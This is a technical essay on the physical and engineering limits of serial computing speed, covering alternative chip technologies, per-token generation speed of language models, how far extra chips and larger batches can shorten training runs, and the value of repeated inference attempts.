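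These circuits also have to stay at about 4 kelvin. Johnson estimates that the most energy-efficient superconducting logic uses 100,000 times less energy than silicon for a four-bit addition, and still about 100 times less once cooling is included. This type is not the one that holds the speed record. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. Its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips also shrinks considerably once cooling is included.

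### Other channel materials

Electrons move faster in some materials than in silicon. In 2014, Northrop Grumman used transistors made with indium phosphide to demonstrate an amplifier that worked at one terahertz (1,000 gigahertz). Such circuits contain few transistors and process radio signals rather than run long programs. IEEE lists uneven quality, leakage by tunneling and the cost of new factories as the main problems with using this family of materials in ordinary processors.

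Transistor channels made from carbon nanotubes or sheets only a few atoms thick are so thin that a gate can control them even when they are very short. Semiconductor Digest describes these materials as possible successors to thin silicon ribbons. Complete circuits are still at an early stage. In 2025, a team at Fudan University built a 32-bit processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors, but its clock ran at kilohertz speeds. A team at Penn State built a simpler computer from two such materials. It ran at up to 25 kilohertz, 200,000 times slower than a 5-gigahertz chip. Much of this gap comes from immature manufacturing, so these speeds are a poor guide to how fast the materials could eventually be. Even with excellent transistors, such a chip would still need better wires.

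### Photonics

Photonic circuits can move data quickly by sending light through narrow channels in a chip. In silicon, light travels at roughly a quarter of its speed in a vacuum, but still much faster than a signal in a thin metal wire, and the delay grows only in proportion to distance. TSMC (2026) says placing its optical transmitter inside the chip's package cuts latency tenfold compared with a plug-in version on the circuit board. The transmitter sends 200 billion bits a second through each modulator, the part that writes data onto the light.

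Light can also do some of the arithmetic. Beams travelling through a grid of adjustable components can multiply a list of numbers by a stored table in a single pass. In 2025, the company Lightelligence reported a system with more than 16,000 optical components that used a 64-by-64 table and ran at up to 1 gigahertz. This helps with the wide operations inside a neural network's layer, but those are already the easiest part to do in parallel.

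General-purpose optical processors are much harder to build. Beams of light normally pass through one another, so one beam cannot easily switch another as a transistor's gate switches a current. Designers therefore convert the light back into electrical signals for most logic and for storage, which takes time and energy. Optical components also cannot be much smaller than the light's wavelength, about a micrometer, so a chip can hold far fewer of them than transistors.

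### A limit of physics or of power and cost

This evidence could suggest that chips are close to a physical limit. The thermal voltage and the scattering of electrons in narrow copper wires both follow from laws of nature. A signal that crosses a core and returns in one cycle travels at more than a tenth of the speed of light. Each new generation of chips brings only small gains, and overclocking records have barely risen.

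But most of these facts concern silicon chips of roughly the present design. A circuit at 77 kelvin has a much lower thermal voltage, a superconducting wire has almost no resistance, and signals travel a shorter distance in a smaller core. Present chips use hundreds of thousands of times Landauer's minimum energy per operation. The evidence therefore suggests that power and cost limit present silicon, more than it suggests a general limit on computing speed. It gives much less support to the idea that a faster replacement is close. Cold silicon is the only alternative with a complete, modern processor, and a twofold gain there would be a good result.

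Memory delays also limit speed. A processor with a clock ten times as fast would still wait 80 nanoseconds for main memory unless engineers improved the memory too. In the example above, with one wait every 1,000 instructions, the faster clock would cut the total time from 130 nanoseconds to 85, making the processor about 50% faster.

Some customers would pay for even a modest gain in serial speed. Financial trading firms already buy servers with overclocked processors because acting a few nanoseconds earlier can make them money. Most large buyers instead want the most computing per watt and per dollar, which slower cores provide. A new technology for serial speed would need factories costing tens of billions of dollars, and trading firms are too small a market to pay for them.

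## How fast a language model can produce one token after another

A good estimate of how fast a language model thinks starts with the steps that have to happen, in order, before the next token appears. Dividing a GPU's clock speed by the firing rate of neurons gives a poor estimate. The clock ticks tens of millions of times while a leading model writes one token, but the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips.

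### The making of one token

The model turns the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers. In each layer, a part called attention combines this list with numbers stored for all the earlier tokens. A second part multiplies the result by large tables of weights. In a common design called "mixture of experts", the second part has many separate tables, and the model uses a few of them for each token. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, chooses one, and starts again with that token as its input.

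A large model's weights don't fit in a GPU's on-chip memory, so for every token the GPU has to fetch the ones it needs from separate memory chips. Nvidia's B200 can read about 8 trillion bytes a second, or 16 trillion weights if each takes half a byte. With a single user, each weight is needed for only one multiplication and one addition per token, which uses less than 1% of the B200's arithmetic capacity. Doubling the clock speed without improving the memory would therefore barely speed up token production.

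Companies use the idle capacity by applying each weight, once it arrives, to a whole batch of users' tokens. Larger batches slow each pass because the chip has to read every user's stored notes and because different users' tokens often need different experts.

### A lower bound on the time per token

For one user, a forward pass takes at least this long:

time per token ≥ active weights in bytes / memory bandwidth + layers × communication delay per layer

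Active weights are the ones the model uses for this token, and bandwidth is the number of bytes memory delivers per second. The second term is zero if one chip does everything. The formula leaves out arithmetic and the stored notes, so real times are longer.

*DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* describes one example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, whose weights anyone can download. It has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token. At half a byte per weight, the active weights take up 24.5 gigabytes. A B200 reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it would take 3.1 milliseconds to read them, which limits one chip to about 330 tokens a second. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU reads about 22,000 gigabytes a second and would take 1.1 milliseconds.

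However, the model takes up 800 gigabytes and a B200 has only 192 gigabytes of memory. Suppose the model has 60 layers. Its owner could put the first 12 on one chip, the next 12 on a second, and so on across five chips. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. It solves the storage problem but doesn't speed up a single answer, because the chips work on each token one after another.

In November 2025 Simon Willison quoted the developer Awni Hannun, who had split Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, between two desktop Macs and got 15 tokens a second. The model uses about 32 billion weights per token, or 16 gigabytes at half a byte each. A Mac of that type reads about 800 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights limits the speed to about 50 tokens a second, more than three times what Hannun measured.

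### Splitting each layer

Several chips can write one answer faster only if they work on the same layer at once. In tensor parallelism, each chip stores a slice of every table of weights and calculates part of the result. The chips must combine their partial results before the next part of the layer can start. With two exchanges per layer, a 60-layer model needs 120 exchanges for every token.

Suppose an exchange takes 3 microseconds between two chips, and one microsecond more each time the number of chips doubles. For the DeepSeek model on B200s, the formula gives:

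| Chips per layer | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 3.06 | 0 | 3.06 | 330 |
| 2 (if the model fitted) | 1.53 | 0.36 | 1.89 | 530 |
| 4 (if the model fitted) | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.25 | 800 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1,020 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1,100 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1,070 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 990 |

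Eight chips are about three times as fast as one, but sixteen are only 8% faster than eight, and 64 are slower than eight. With 64 chips, each chip reads its slice almost instantly, and nearly all the time is spent on exchanges between chips, which take longer as the group grows. Gunther's formula for workers who have to coordinate shows the same pattern. The point at which adding chips starts to reduce speed depends on the assumed delays, but even if an exchange always took 5 microseconds, no number of chips could produce more than about 1,670 tokens a second.

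Real systems run well below these limits. In 2026 the open-source project vLLM, which develops software for running language models, reported 163 tokens a second, or 6.1 milliseconds per token, for a single user of Qwen 3.5 397B with the work split eight ways. The model uses 17 billion weights per token. At one byte per weight, even eight of Nvidia's older H100s could read them in about 0.6 milliseconds. Exchanges between chips might add about as much again. Much of the remaining time probably goes on starting the many small operations in each layer, each of which has a fixed delay. The project's engineers reduced these delays by fusing several operations into one.

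DeepSeek's own service produces 78.1 tokens a second, about a thirteenth of the upper bound for eight B200s. A company that serves many users at once has little reason to approach that bound unless customers pay for speed.

### The 2024 estimate of 50 tokens a second

In 2024, a widely read post titled *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* criticized comparing the speed of processor clocks with that of neurons. It pointed out that on Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, accessing the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 clock cycles, and accessing the next level takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two tables of numbers, however small, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip's arithmetic units takes about 100 microseconds.

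The post assumed a model with 100 layers, each needing two such multiplications in a row. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce only 50 tokens a second, one after another, however many users the chip serves in parallel.

The criticism of clock speeds still holds, but 50 tokens a second was never a firm limit. It assumes 100 microseconds per multiplication, which applies only if the chip has to use its arithmetic units efficiently, and a company that sells speed can leave most of them idle. At the post's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. Three other assumptions no longer hold, because designers now split layers across chips, keep weights in on-chip memory, and get several tokens from one pass.

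The post also estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. It concluded that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But this conclusion confuses throughput with serial speed. If neurons needed 5 milliseconds for each of 100 layers, a brain running the model would take half a second per pass, so it could write only two tokens a second in sequence, whatever its total capacity.

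One commenter replied that engineers could build a separate multiplier for every connection in a network. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has, but each layer could run about a million times as fast as a layer of neurons. Another commenter objected that a single piece of silicon with 10¹⁵ multipliers, roughly enough for a brain, would cover about two square kilometers, so light would need several microseconds to cross it. Dividing the layers among many chips would shorten the distance most signals travel. The first commenter accepted that nobody would build such a machine for now, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon.

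### Keeping the weights on the chip

A less extreme approach is to keep all the weights in the fast but bulky memory beside the arithmetic units. Groq is one of the companies that do this. Each of its first-generation chips holds only about 230 megabytes, so the DeepSeek model would need about 3,500 of them.

Cerebras instead makes a single chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other companies cut into many dies. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that each wafer holds 44 gigabytes and that tokens flow through layers spread over several wafers. The DeepSeek model would need at least 19 wafers.

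The company's CS-4 system, announced in August 2026, contains three wafers. 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives their combined memory bandwidth as 129.6 quadrillion bytes a second. Each wafer would then have about 5,400 times the bandwidth of a B200. The report also says that the delay between wafers has fallen from about 5 microseconds to 2. At that delay, a trip through 19 wafers and back to the first would take 38 microseconds.

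On GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model, the CS-4 generates over 4,400 tokens a second for each user, or one every 227 microseconds. The model has 36 layers, so each takes about 6 microseconds. Reading weights can account for only a little of this time. Most of it is probably spent moving data around the wafer and waiting for earlier operations to finish.

Clock speed matters more in this design. *Cerebras Systems présente son nouveau système de serveurs à l'échelle d'un rack* explains that the CS-4 achieves its gains by running the existing chip at about twice its former clock speed. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* claims up to twice the speed per wafer. On-chip memory bandwidth also doubled, so the cores do not wait longer for weights, as they would in a GPU with a faster clock and the same memory.

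The extra speed takes a lot of hardware. Nineteen wafers would fill seven CS-4 systems, which together use roughly 900 kilowatts, while eight B200s use about 8 kilowatts. The wafers can work on other users' tokens while one user's token is elsewhere in the chain, so each user's share of the hardware and power is much smaller than these totals.

Reading a prompt needs less of this expensive memory, because a model can process all its tokens in parallel. Some companies therefore use GPUs for the prompt and wafers for the answer, a combination similar to the crew of slow workers and one fast worker described earlier. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that combines the two and aims for up to 3,000 tokens a second.

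### Measured speeds in late 2026

The first seven rows below come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which gives independent measurements from autumn 2026. Ranges cover different settings of the same model. The last two rows are company figures. The last column compares each speed with a typical adult, who reads about 240 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. (The 10 tokens a second in the first section is a fast reader's pace.)

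| Model | Tokens per second | Times a typical reader's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50–67 | 9–13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–94 | 14–18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89–99 | 17–19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 204–253 | 38–47 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 220 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast tier | Up to 750 | 140 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras CS-4 | Over 4,400 | 830 |

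On their standard tiers, the most capable models are still no more than about twice as fast as the 2024 estimate. They are much more capable than 2024's models, and the companies that run them have evidently used most of the hardware gains to improve models and cut costs rather than to generate tokens faster.

Cerebras claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. On GPT-OSS-120B, it is 17 to 22 times as fast as the speeds that Artificial Analysis lists for the same model.

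Customers can also pay for more speed from a leading model. OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* describes GPT-5.6 Sol running on Cerebras hardware at up to 14 times the standard speed, at first only for selected customers. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, October 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra ran at up to eight times the speed of its standard tier on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. A large part of the gap between standard and fast service therefore comes from software and from how companies share chips among users, and companies can close that part without fitting all the weights in on-chip memory. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes a cheaper way to get more speed, Fast mode, which still costs more per token than standard service.

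### Speculative decoding

A large model normally needs a full pass for each token, but it can check several proposed tokens in one pass, just as it processes a prompt. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens in order. The large model then processes all of them in parallel and finds the first one it would not have produced. It keeps the tokens before that one and adds one of its own, so every pass produces at least one token.

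If the large model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as without the draft. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a slightly more complicated test ensures that the final text still follows exactly the large model's probabilities. Suppose the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gives it probability q. The system accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. If it rejects the token, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the draft model did, with chances proportional to the difference.

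If each drafted token has an independent chance a of acceptance and the draft is g tokens long, the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With an 80% chance and four drafted tokens, this comes to 3.4 tokens. If writing each drafted token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the whole round takes as long as 1.2 passes and the speed-up is 2.8 times. With a 50% chance, the speed-up is only 1.6 times. Longer drafts don't help much, because a mistake makes all the drafted tokens after it useless. At 80%, a 20-token draft produces an average of 5.0 tokens but takes as long as two passes, so the speed-up falls to 2.5 times.

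Measured gains are similar. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google published the method in 2022 and reported that it made an 11-billion-weight model 2.3 to 3.4 times faster at translation and summarization. In 2023, a DeepMind team reported speed-ups of 1.9 to 2.5 times for a 70-billion-weight model, with the largest gain in writing computer code, which is often predictable.

The method depends on spare arithmetic capacity. With one user, the large model can check five tokens in nearly the same time as one, because it reads each weight once for all of them. In a large batch, the arithmetic units are already busy, so checking tokens that the model then rejects can slow output for every user. Mixture-of-experts models also gain less, because the drafted tokens may need different experts, which means reading more weights. The method is still common now, and DeepSeek includes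 an optional module for it with the model in the example above.

### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model works on a whole block of tokens in each pass. If it finishes a 256-token block in 32 passes, it produces an average of eight tokens per pass. Each pass involves more arithmetic than an ordinary one-token pass. If it takes twice as long, the model produces tokens four times as fast as a model that generates one per pass.

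Mercury 2.5 is a model of this kind. It produces 1,178 tokens a second, nearly three times as many as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which ranks third after Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5. An earlier version, Mercury 2, reached 939 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. In 2025 its developer, Inception, reported that two coding models produced 737 and 1,109 tokens a second on H100s, and that they were up to ten times as fast as ordinary fast models of similar quality. The rankings cannot show how much of this speed comes from diffusion, because the models also differ in size and hardware. The 2026 ranking also gives no intelligence score for Mercury 2.5, so its speed is not evidence that diffusion could make the most capable models equally fast.

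Tokens written at the same time may depend on one another, which can cause mistakes. Suppose a model has to fill two blanks with the name of a city, and both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would fit. If it fills each blank separately, it may write "New Angeles". More passes let it correct such mistakes but take more time. Unlike speculative decoding, diffusion has no large model to guarantee the same text as writing one token at a time. For problems with long chains of steps, extra passes don't remove the limits on depth described earlier.

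### Comparison with people

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. GPT-6 Astra writes 15 to 20 times as fast on its standard tier, and GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to about 225 times as fast on its fastest tier. These ratios are far more realistic than the ratios in the millions that come from comparing chip clock speeds with neurons, but they only compare rates of output, and the amount of thought per token varies. People do much of their thinking without words, and a model that reasons in text may write thousands of tokens on a question that a specialist answers at a glance.

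Claude Opus 5.5 writes 94 tokens a second at its maximum setting, but Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 627 seconds before the first token of its answer. If it reasoned at the same pace during the wait, it wrote about 59,000 tokens before answering. Mercury 2.5 started its answer in less than four seconds.

Another rough comparison is the number of steps a brain and a model can each do in sequence per second. At 5 milliseconds per step, a brain can do 200. A 60-layer model writing 60 tokens a second goes through 3,600 layers, 18 times as many, and GPT-OSS-120B on a CS-4 goes through about 160,000, or 800 times as many. These ratios don't measure how much faster a model thinks either, because a layer and a step in the brain do very different amounts of work.

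The comparison with reading is between how fast a model writes and how fast a person reads. A model can read a long document in seconds, so its speed advantage over people is much larger for reading than for writing.

Finally, many tasks involve waiting for things other than tokens, such as for programs to run. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast tier can write up to 14 times as fast as the standard tier, but finished a set of professional tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the standard tier's time went on other things. In that case, even producing tokens instantly would speed up the tasks by a factor of less than nine.

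The share can be much larger. *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026) describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to track down a fault in a graphics driver. The fix was one line of code, but finding it took 24 test changes and 18 restarts of the computer. If each restart took two minutes, the restarts alone would take 36 minutes, however fast the model produced tokens.

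## Using more chips to shorten a training run

Training a language model is also a chain of steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure its loss, which is how badly it predicted each next token. They then work backward through the layers to calculate the gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Finally, they move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next step starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until the current step finishes.

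The length of a run is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which trained for about two months on around 16,000 GPUs. A company with more chips can use larger batches, which reduces the number of steps, or divide the work of each step more finely, which reduces the time per step, but both methods eventually stop helping.

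### Data parallelism and the critical batch size

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. This works because the examples in a batch do not depend on one another.

A larger batch makes each step more useful because it gives a more accurate gradient. The gradient from a random batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. With a very small batch, most of the update is noise, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. The gradient from a very large batch is already close to the gradient over all the data, so doubling the batch adds almost nothing.

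McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for reaching a given loss:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

The minimum is the number of steps that even an unlimited batch would need. Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the amount of data:

data = minimum data × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

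The critical batch size is the minimum data divided by the minimum steps. A run at that size takes twice the minimum of each. Suppose a run starts at one ninth of the critical batch size. Larger batches then have these effects:

| Batch size, compared with the start | Steps fall by a factor of | Data used, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 | 1.2 times |
| 9 times | 5 | 1.8 times |
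| 36 times | 8 | 4.5 times |
| 81 times | 9 | 9 times |
| Unlimited | Approaches 10 | Unlimited |

The table also shows how many slow chips can replace fast ones. If the number of chips grows with the batch, and exchanging results takes no time, a larger batch doesn't make each step take longer. Chips that are five times slower can then finish the run in the same time if there are nine times as many of them. Chips that are nine times slower need to be 81 times as numerous, and no number of chips can make up for a tenfold slowdown.

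These are the same numbers that Amdahl's law gives for a serial fraction of 10%, although every chip is busy. The extra chips are wasted because the examples they process mostly repeat information in the rest of the batch. The equivalent serial fraction is the starting batch size divided by the sum of the starting and critical batch sizes. A company that starts at 1/99 of the critical size could in principle cut the number of training steps almost a hundredfold. If a company already trains at the critical size, it cannot halve the number of steps, so a larger batch could not make up for chips running at half the speed.

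### What the critical batch size grows with

McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from about 20 images, for a simple network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The critical size typically grew at least tenfold during a run. At first a model makes obvious mistakes, and a few examples are enough to show how to improve it. As it gets better, its remaining mistakes become harder to detect among the noise, so it takes more examples to show how to fix them.

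For language models, the critical batch size depends much more on the amount of training data than on the size of the model. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. When they kept the data fixed, a model eight times as large had a critical batch size only about 20% larger, according to their fitted curve. When they kept the model fixed and increased the data, the critical batch size rose clearly. They defined it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than at the best batch size, while McCandlish and colleagues defined it as the size at which a run needs twice the minimum, so the two papers' absolute figures are not comparable.

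*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) used the original definition and different training methods, and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues' results give nearly the same rate. If this rate holds for larger runs, a model trained on 100 times as much data can use batches ten times as large but still needs ten times as many sequential steps, so more chips can offset only part of the increase in training time.

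Developers can also choose a model that is easier to train in parallel. A smaller model needs more data to reach the same loss, which raises the critical batch size, and each of its training steps takes less computation. Bergsma and colleagues found that, with large batches, models with 266 million weights trained on 80 tokens per weight gave better combinations of loss, training time and computation than models with 610 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight.

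### Where the original method fails

Finding the critical batch size directly takes many training runs. McCandlish and colleagues proposed an estimate that takes less computation, the gradient noise scale. Its simple form is the total variance of the gradients from single examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In their tests, it was usually within about a factor of ten of the critical batch size.

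The noise scale did much worse on two more recent language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, took saved copies from different points in training and continued each one for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes, to find the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than this batch size, and for the larger model the two did not follow the same trend. The derivation of the noise scale assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, but language models normally train with Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that adjusts the size of the change for each weight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition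 but not an exact estimate.

Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. They therefore started training a model with a small batch and doubled the batch size twice during the run. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. The leveling off is hard to reconcile with the finding that the critical batch size grows steadily as the square root of the data, and Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the two findings are consistent.

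The formula also implies that the smallest possible batch always uses the least data, but in practice very small batches do worse. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a different formula for the loss, with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. Under this formula, the best batch size grows with roughly the 0.57 power of the amount of data and does not depend on model size. The largest batch size that wastes at most 5% of the computation is only about four times the smallest.

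*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the original theory no longer applies to the way developers train many leading models. They now often keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. During the constant phase, runs with larger batches needed more data to reach a moderate loss but less data to reach a low one, which the original formula does not allow. However, the experiments used the same learning rate for batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, while McCandlish and colleagues tuned it for each batch size. Part of the reversal may come from a learning rate that was too high for the small batches. The replacement formula still has a minimum number of steps, which limits how far larger batches can shorten the chain of steps.

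The limit also depends on the optimizer. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer needs 10–15% less data than AdamW, a common version of Adam, and that this advantage persists or grows with larger batches. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), increasing the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best loss by at most 0.004 in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. Based on Zhang and colleagues' curve, the critical batch size for that much data would be only about a million tokens.

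### Exchanging results within a step

Chips also have to exchange results within every step. In data parallelism, each copy of the model must receive nearly two numbers per weight to get the averaged gradient. If the chips also split the layers among themselves, as they do when they generate text, they have to exchange partial results in both the forward and backward passes.

Large runs combine several ways of dividing the work. Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion weights, was trained on 4,096 GPUs. These held 64 copies of the model, each divided into eight groups of layers, with every layer split across eight chips. The eight groups form a pipeline. To keep them all busy, engineers cut each copy's share of the batch into smaller pieces and send them through one after another. With 32 pieces and a simple schedule, the chips would be idle for 18% of the time, while the pipeline fills and empties.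 Newer schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time, but they also need enough pieces.

Chips are less efficient when they work on smaller pieces. Halving the number of rows and columns in two square tables of numbers cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth, but cuts the data the chip has to move only to a quarter. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. If the tables have fewer than about 900 rows and columns, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

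### The largest run that fits in three months

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation. They measured the size of a run by its total arithmetic operations and assumed about 20 tokens of data per weight, a common rule for using computing efficiently. For three-month runs on H100s, they estimated that efficiency would start to fall seriously at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that beyond about 2 × 10³¹, no number of chips could finish in time.

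The higher limit comes from the delay in each layer. Suppose a model has 120 layers with two multiplications each, and each multiplication together with the exchange after it takes at least 9 microseconds. Going forward and backward through the model then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allow at most 1.8 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, that is enough to train a model with roughly 400 trillion weights.

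If the batch size and number of layers stay the same, both limits grow with the square of the time available, so they also show how far extra chips could shorten a smaller run. A run of 10²⁷ operations that now takes three months could finish in about 20 days before efficiency started to fall seriously. It would need about 14 million steps at 4.3 milliseconds each, so it would take at least about 17 hours.

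Both limits are also proportional to the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so they depend heavily on how the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it rises with the 1/6 power of the computing used. Epoch AI recalculated the lower limit with the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues had found. The table gives the size at which three-month runs on H100s start to lose efficiency under different assumptions, for models that use all their weights for every token:

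| Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| Existing links and slow batch growth | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| The fastest existing links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| The fastest links and ten times shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Existing links, with Zhang and colleagues' batch growth | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Existing links, with batch growth reported by DeepSeek | 3 × 10³³ |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last figure rather optimistic. Bergsma and colleagues' later results support a figure closer to 3 × 10³⁰. If data grows with the square root of computing, as the 20-token rule implies, their finding means the critical batch size rises with about the 1/4 power of computing, close to Zhang and colleagues' rate. The simulation also ignores chip failures, so real runs may lose efficiency sooner.

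The largest known run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the computing used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 10²⁷ operations, a twentieth of the original lower limit and a 3,000th of the revised one. Epoch AI expected runs to reach the original limit in about three years, although at that growth rate it would take closer to four. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* considered these delays along with power, chip production and data, and judged that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

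Delays between chips were negligible in the largest runs of 2024, because a typical multiplication took one to ten milliseconds. Companies could therefore still train larger models mainly by adding chips. They could also train for longer, and tripling a run from three months to nine would raise both limits ninefold. But Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not economical, because the hardware and methods may become obsolete before the model is finished.

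### Synchronizing less often

Copies of a model can train for many steps before averaging their results. In a method called DiLoCo, each copy trains on its own data for hundreds of steps, then sends out the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes, uses the average to update a shared model and sends that model back to every copy.

DiLoCo greatly reduces communication by averaging the copies less often. With eight copies of a 10-billion-weight model and two bytes per number, each copy receives about 35 gigabytes at every step under ordinary data parallelism. Averaging once every 500 steps reduces this to about 70 megabytes per step. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that researchers have cut communication by a factor of up to 500 on models with up to 10 billion weights. With up to eight copies, DiLoCo predicted text as well as ordinary data parallelism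 did, even when each exchange was delayed by several seconds. This is good evidence that averaging less often does little harm to prediction at this scale, but leading models are far larger and train on many more chips.

Newer versions reduce communication further. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the time between exchanges and needs 27% fewer than DiLoCo in initial training, with no loss of performance. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly even after an exchange, so they spend less time waiting for one another.

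These methods make it easier to train one model across distant data centers, but they do little to shorten the chain of steps. Each copy still has to make its updates in order, and every update requires a forward and backward pass through all the layers. If the chips within a copy split those layers, they have to exchange results as often as before.

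## One long chain of reasoning or many attempts and agents

A company can also spend extra computation after training, on each problem it gives the model. Suppose the budget for a hard problem is 100,000 tokens. The model could write one chain of thought of that length, make ten separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or run as a team of ten agents that divide the problem. At 100 tokens a second, the single chain takes about 17 minutes. The ten attempts run at the same time and finish in under two minutes, as does the team if its agents rarely wait for one another.

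### Many independent attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. This gives:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 29 give 95%. When p is small, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, or 300 if p is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

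The formula is misleading when attempts tend to fail together. A model that lacks a fact or misreads a question will often make the same mistake every time. The table compares three sets of problems on which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average:

| Attempts per problem | Every problem has a 10% chance | Half have a 20% chance, half have none | One in ten is certain, the rest have no chance |
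|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per problem cannot distinguish these sets. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the gains from repeated attempts shrink. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computation.

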